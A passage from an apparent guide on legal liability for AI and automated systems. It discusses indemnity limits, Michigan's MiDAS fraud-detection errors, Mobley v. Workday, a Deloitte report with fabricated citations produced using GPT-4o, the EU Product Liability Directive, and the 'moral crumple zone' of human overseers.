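An indemnity is also worth only as much as the supplier can and must pay. Suppose the consultancy limits its liability to its fee of €150,000. If 2,500 applicants each recover €500 from the retailer, the retailer pays €1.25 million and the indemnity covers 12% of it. Some countries restrict indemnities for regulatory fines, so that the fine hurts the company that broke the rule.

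Under the GDPR, if the retailer and the consultancy are both responsible for unlawful processing that causes damage, an applicant can claim the full compensation from either of them. The company that pays can then recover the other's share, and their contract and records matter at that stage.

### Michigan: the state paid and the vendors did not

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' information with employers' records to look for fraud. When the two differed, the system could send the claimant a questionnaire, treat a missing or unsatisfactory answer as fraud, and demand repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended.

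The agency later reviewed its findings of fraud from the system's first two years. Of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Another 22,589 had involved some human interaction, and 44% of those were wrong. The lower rate doesn't show how many errors people caught, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Still, nearly 10,000 findings that involved a person were wrong, and each could have satisfied a clause requiring "human review".

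The claimants did better against the state than against its suppliers. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court let them seek damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed later that year to settle for $20 million. A separate federal suit, *Cahoo v. SAS*, also named three companies that had worked on the system: SAS Institute, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. No court held any of them liable, and in 2023 a federal appeals court upheld judgment for the remaining defendants.

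The federal claims relied on a civil rights statute aimed at people who exercise the state's power, which fits a software company poorly, so the outcome doesn't establish that the vendors did good work. It does show that the people affected may have no practical claim against a supplier unless the law gives them one, because they are not parties to its contract. A public client that expects its vendor to share such a loss has to arrange that in advance.

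### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

American employment law may apply to vendors more directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools and had been rejected every time. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

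In July 2024, a federal court in California refused to dismiss the main claims. It held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated the traditional task of screening out applicants to Workday. The court rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. It also distinguished tools that recommend or reject candidates from software that only applies an employer's own rules, as a spreadsheet does.

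An ordinary record can undermine a claim of human review. In his complaint, Mobley says he applied for a job at 12.55 a.m. and was rejected at 1.50 a.m. An employer could answer this with a log showing that a recruiter on a night shift had opened his file, but a policy stating that people make all decisions would not help it much.

In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Two months later the court extended the action to applicants scored or ranked by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate, and a trial court's view of agency does not bind other courts. A supplier should check the docket before relying on the case as evidence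 that it is or is not liable.

If the reasoning is upheld, a consultancy whose tool recommends "reject" is much closer to Workday than to a spreadsheet maker. It should then test for discrimination to protect itself as well as the client.

### Deloitte: the supplier's own review failed

In the third dispute, the supplier failed to check its work properly and the client published it with the errors in it. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and software the department used to penalise jobseekers who missed their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt.

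Deloitte supplied a corrected version that October, in which it disclosed that the team had used a language model, GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a client pays for such a report partly so that it can rely on the reasons behind the recommendations.

The errors were much easier to catch than a wrong judgment about a job applicant. The first version listed 141 references, and one person could have looked them all up in under 12 hours at five minutes each. The client could not safely have relied on a small sample. If a tenth of the references were false, a random sample of ten would include no false ones about one time in three.

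A consultancy's contract should therefore cover its own use of AI as well as the client's. The contract could require the consultancy to disclose where it used AI, have a named person open every source and check every quotation against it, and give the client the completed checklist with the report. The remedy also needs thought, because a partial refund may be adequate for a bad footnote but would not help applicants if the retailer had chosen its ranking tool because of research that did not exist.

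### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether or not it comes inside a device. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

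The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Under its preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. A rejected applicant who lost only the chance of a job would therefore have no claim under the directive and would have to rely on equal treatment law, the GDPR or national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

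The directive matters much more to a consultancy that supplies software for medical devices or machines. Suppose software in an insulin pump calculates a dangerous dose, and the nurse overseeing it misses the warning. The manufacturer can't reduce the patient's compensation by pointing to the nurse's mistake, because another person's contribution doesn't reduce liability for a defect. It may later be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

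Several other rules affect how suppliers and clients divide the work:

- A contract can't exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it comes from an update, or from the lack of a security update, within its control.
- Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, can become liable as its manufacturer.
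- If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

The directive defines a manufacturer as someone who develops a product, and also as someone who has it made and markets it under their own name. A consultancy that builds medical software to a client's order may have no role under the AI Act if the client is the provider, yet could still be a manufacturer under the directive. Good records also matter under the disclosure rule, because a company with no version history or test results may be unable to rebut a presumption against it.

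### The moral crumple zone

All these rules divide responsibility between organisations, but the overseer may still take the blame personally. Elish developed this idea, which she calls the moral crumple zone, in a 2019 article about accidents with automated systems. Blaming the nearest person also protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that designed it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators believed the valve was closed and made the accident worse. Early accounts focused on their mistakes, while a later presidential commission also found serious faults in training, procedures and the design of the control room.

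In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had done too little to assess risks and keep operators attentive. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

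The operator neglected a real duty, so the idea of a crumple zone should not excuse every careless overseer. It is fairer to ask what a competent person could have done with the same time, information and authority. A recruiter who had five minutes to read the CV and ignored a clear warning should be held responsible. If her manager gave her 54 seconds and the tool hid half the CV, the people who arranged her work are mainly responsible.

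The retailer and the consultancy can put this distinction into their contract and staff rules. They can agree that neither will seek to recover losses from an individual reviewer who acted in good faith, and that any investigation must start with the rota, the queue and the screen she saw. A recruiter should also be able to record that she cannot review the applications properly in the time available. The retailer must then either extend the time or have a named manager accept the risk in writing.
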